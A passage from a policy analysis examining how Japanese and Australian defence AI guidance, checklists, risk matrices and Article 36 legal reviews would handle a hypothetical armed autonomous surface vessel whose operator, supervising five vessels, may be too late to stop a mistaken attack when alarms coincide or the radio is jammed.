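- B-1: the operator controls the vessel by choosing its patrol area and arming it before it sails, and a written procedure sets out who is responsible for what.
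- B-2: an operator who notices a fault reports it, and engineers retrain the software.
- B-5: the software identifies a contact in a fifth of a second.
- B-6: an outlier detector warns the operator about unusual readings.

The B-5 answer draws on a list of measurements in the guideline's appendix. Japan's Ministry of Defense includes latency in that list but explains it as processing speed, which a team can measure without timing a person. The B-6 answer uses the kind of tool the appendix recommends. A reviewer would have good grounds to reject the B-1 answer, because the operator would have to watch the attack for 50 seconds with nothing to press. But the reviewer would need to persuade colleagues that "appropriate timing" means during the attack, not before the vessel leaves port.

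In the appendix, Japan's Ministry of Defense points to American literature for B-2 on testing how people and systems work together, which might prompt a careful team to time its operators.

The project office is the most likely to know the relevant numbers, but it has little reason to report a problem that could delay its vessel. The ministry's AI specialists, or an outside expert if they consulted one, would have to ask for the numbers. If nobody asked, the vessel could finish development and pass to a naval unit. Sailors might discover the problem before then, since the ministry favours lending prototypes to units. They would need a trial with several vessels and more than one alarm, because with a single vessel the operator stops the attack with 15 seconds to spare.

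### The vessel under Australian guidance

An Australian team could start with the Method, though it isn't required to. Under item C of the checklist, on how the AI works with its operators, the team might write, "One operator supervises five vessels and can order any of them to hold fire." That is true and answers the item, but it doesn't mention time. Under item F, testers would check that the order works, and they would find that it does if they tested only one vessel with one alarm.

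The risk matrix would be more useful, provided that somebody had already worked out the 55 seconds. An entry might read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Attacking contacts at sea |
| Ethical issue | The operator may be too late to stop an attack on the wrong boat |
| Risk | High |
| Planned actions | Reduce the firing range to 2.8 km; add an automatic cut-off; time operators with several alarms |
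| Timeline | Before the design is final |
| Expected outcome | The operator can assess one other alarm and still stop the attack |
| Person responsible | Chief weapons engineer |
| Status | Open |

The Method's warning that human intervention can do harm would justify a second entry, for a cut-off that operates during a real attack.

The 2026 policy settings do bind the team. The vessel's Accountable Officer must make sure it has an appropriate control model, but the policy leaves the choice of model to the officer. The officer could describe the operator as "on the loop", which would be accurate as long as the link worked and the alarms came one at a time. The officer could instead require the operator to approve every shot, so that a queue of alarms would delay an attack rather than let it go ahead by default. Australia, Britain and the United States kept a human in the loop in 2025 when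 AI-equipped systems simulated strikes, according to the Australian Government's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026).

The officer must also document the system's limitations. An accurate record would include the fact that the operator can reliably stop only one attack at a time, and none if the link fails. The officer might then limit each operator to two vessels, insist on a cut-off or accept the risk. The officer may face some pressure to accept it, because the Australian Government intends to embrace "greater risk" to bring new technology into service faster.

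Lawyers conducting the Article 36 review might set aside the software's mistake about the rescue boat as a malfunction, outside the weapon's normal use. They would have more trouble setting aside the simultaneous alarms and the radio jamming, because several alarms at once are normal when one person supervises five vessels, and any navy should expect an enemy to jam its radio.

The scenario-based functional review that the Australian Defence Force planned to trial would be the best place to find the problem. A scenario with a rescue boat, a second alarm and a jammed radio would quickly expose it. The reviewers could then approve the vessel on condition that it holds fire when it loses its communications link, or only for waters with no civilian traffic. They could also catch a weapon added late, since arming a surveillance vessel such as the Bluebottle should trigger a new legal review.

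This depends on the Accountable Officer asking for the timings or a reviewer choosing the right scenario. An engineer or operator could also raise the matter, but neither the Method nor the policy settings specifically assign anyone to compare the time an operator needs with the time the weapon allows. If nobody makes the comparison, the officer can sign the documents, the lawyers can complete their review and the vessel can go to sea with a stop function that passed its test. An operator may first learn of the limit when two alarms arrive together. If an attack followed, the policy settings would make it easy to identify the official accountable for it.
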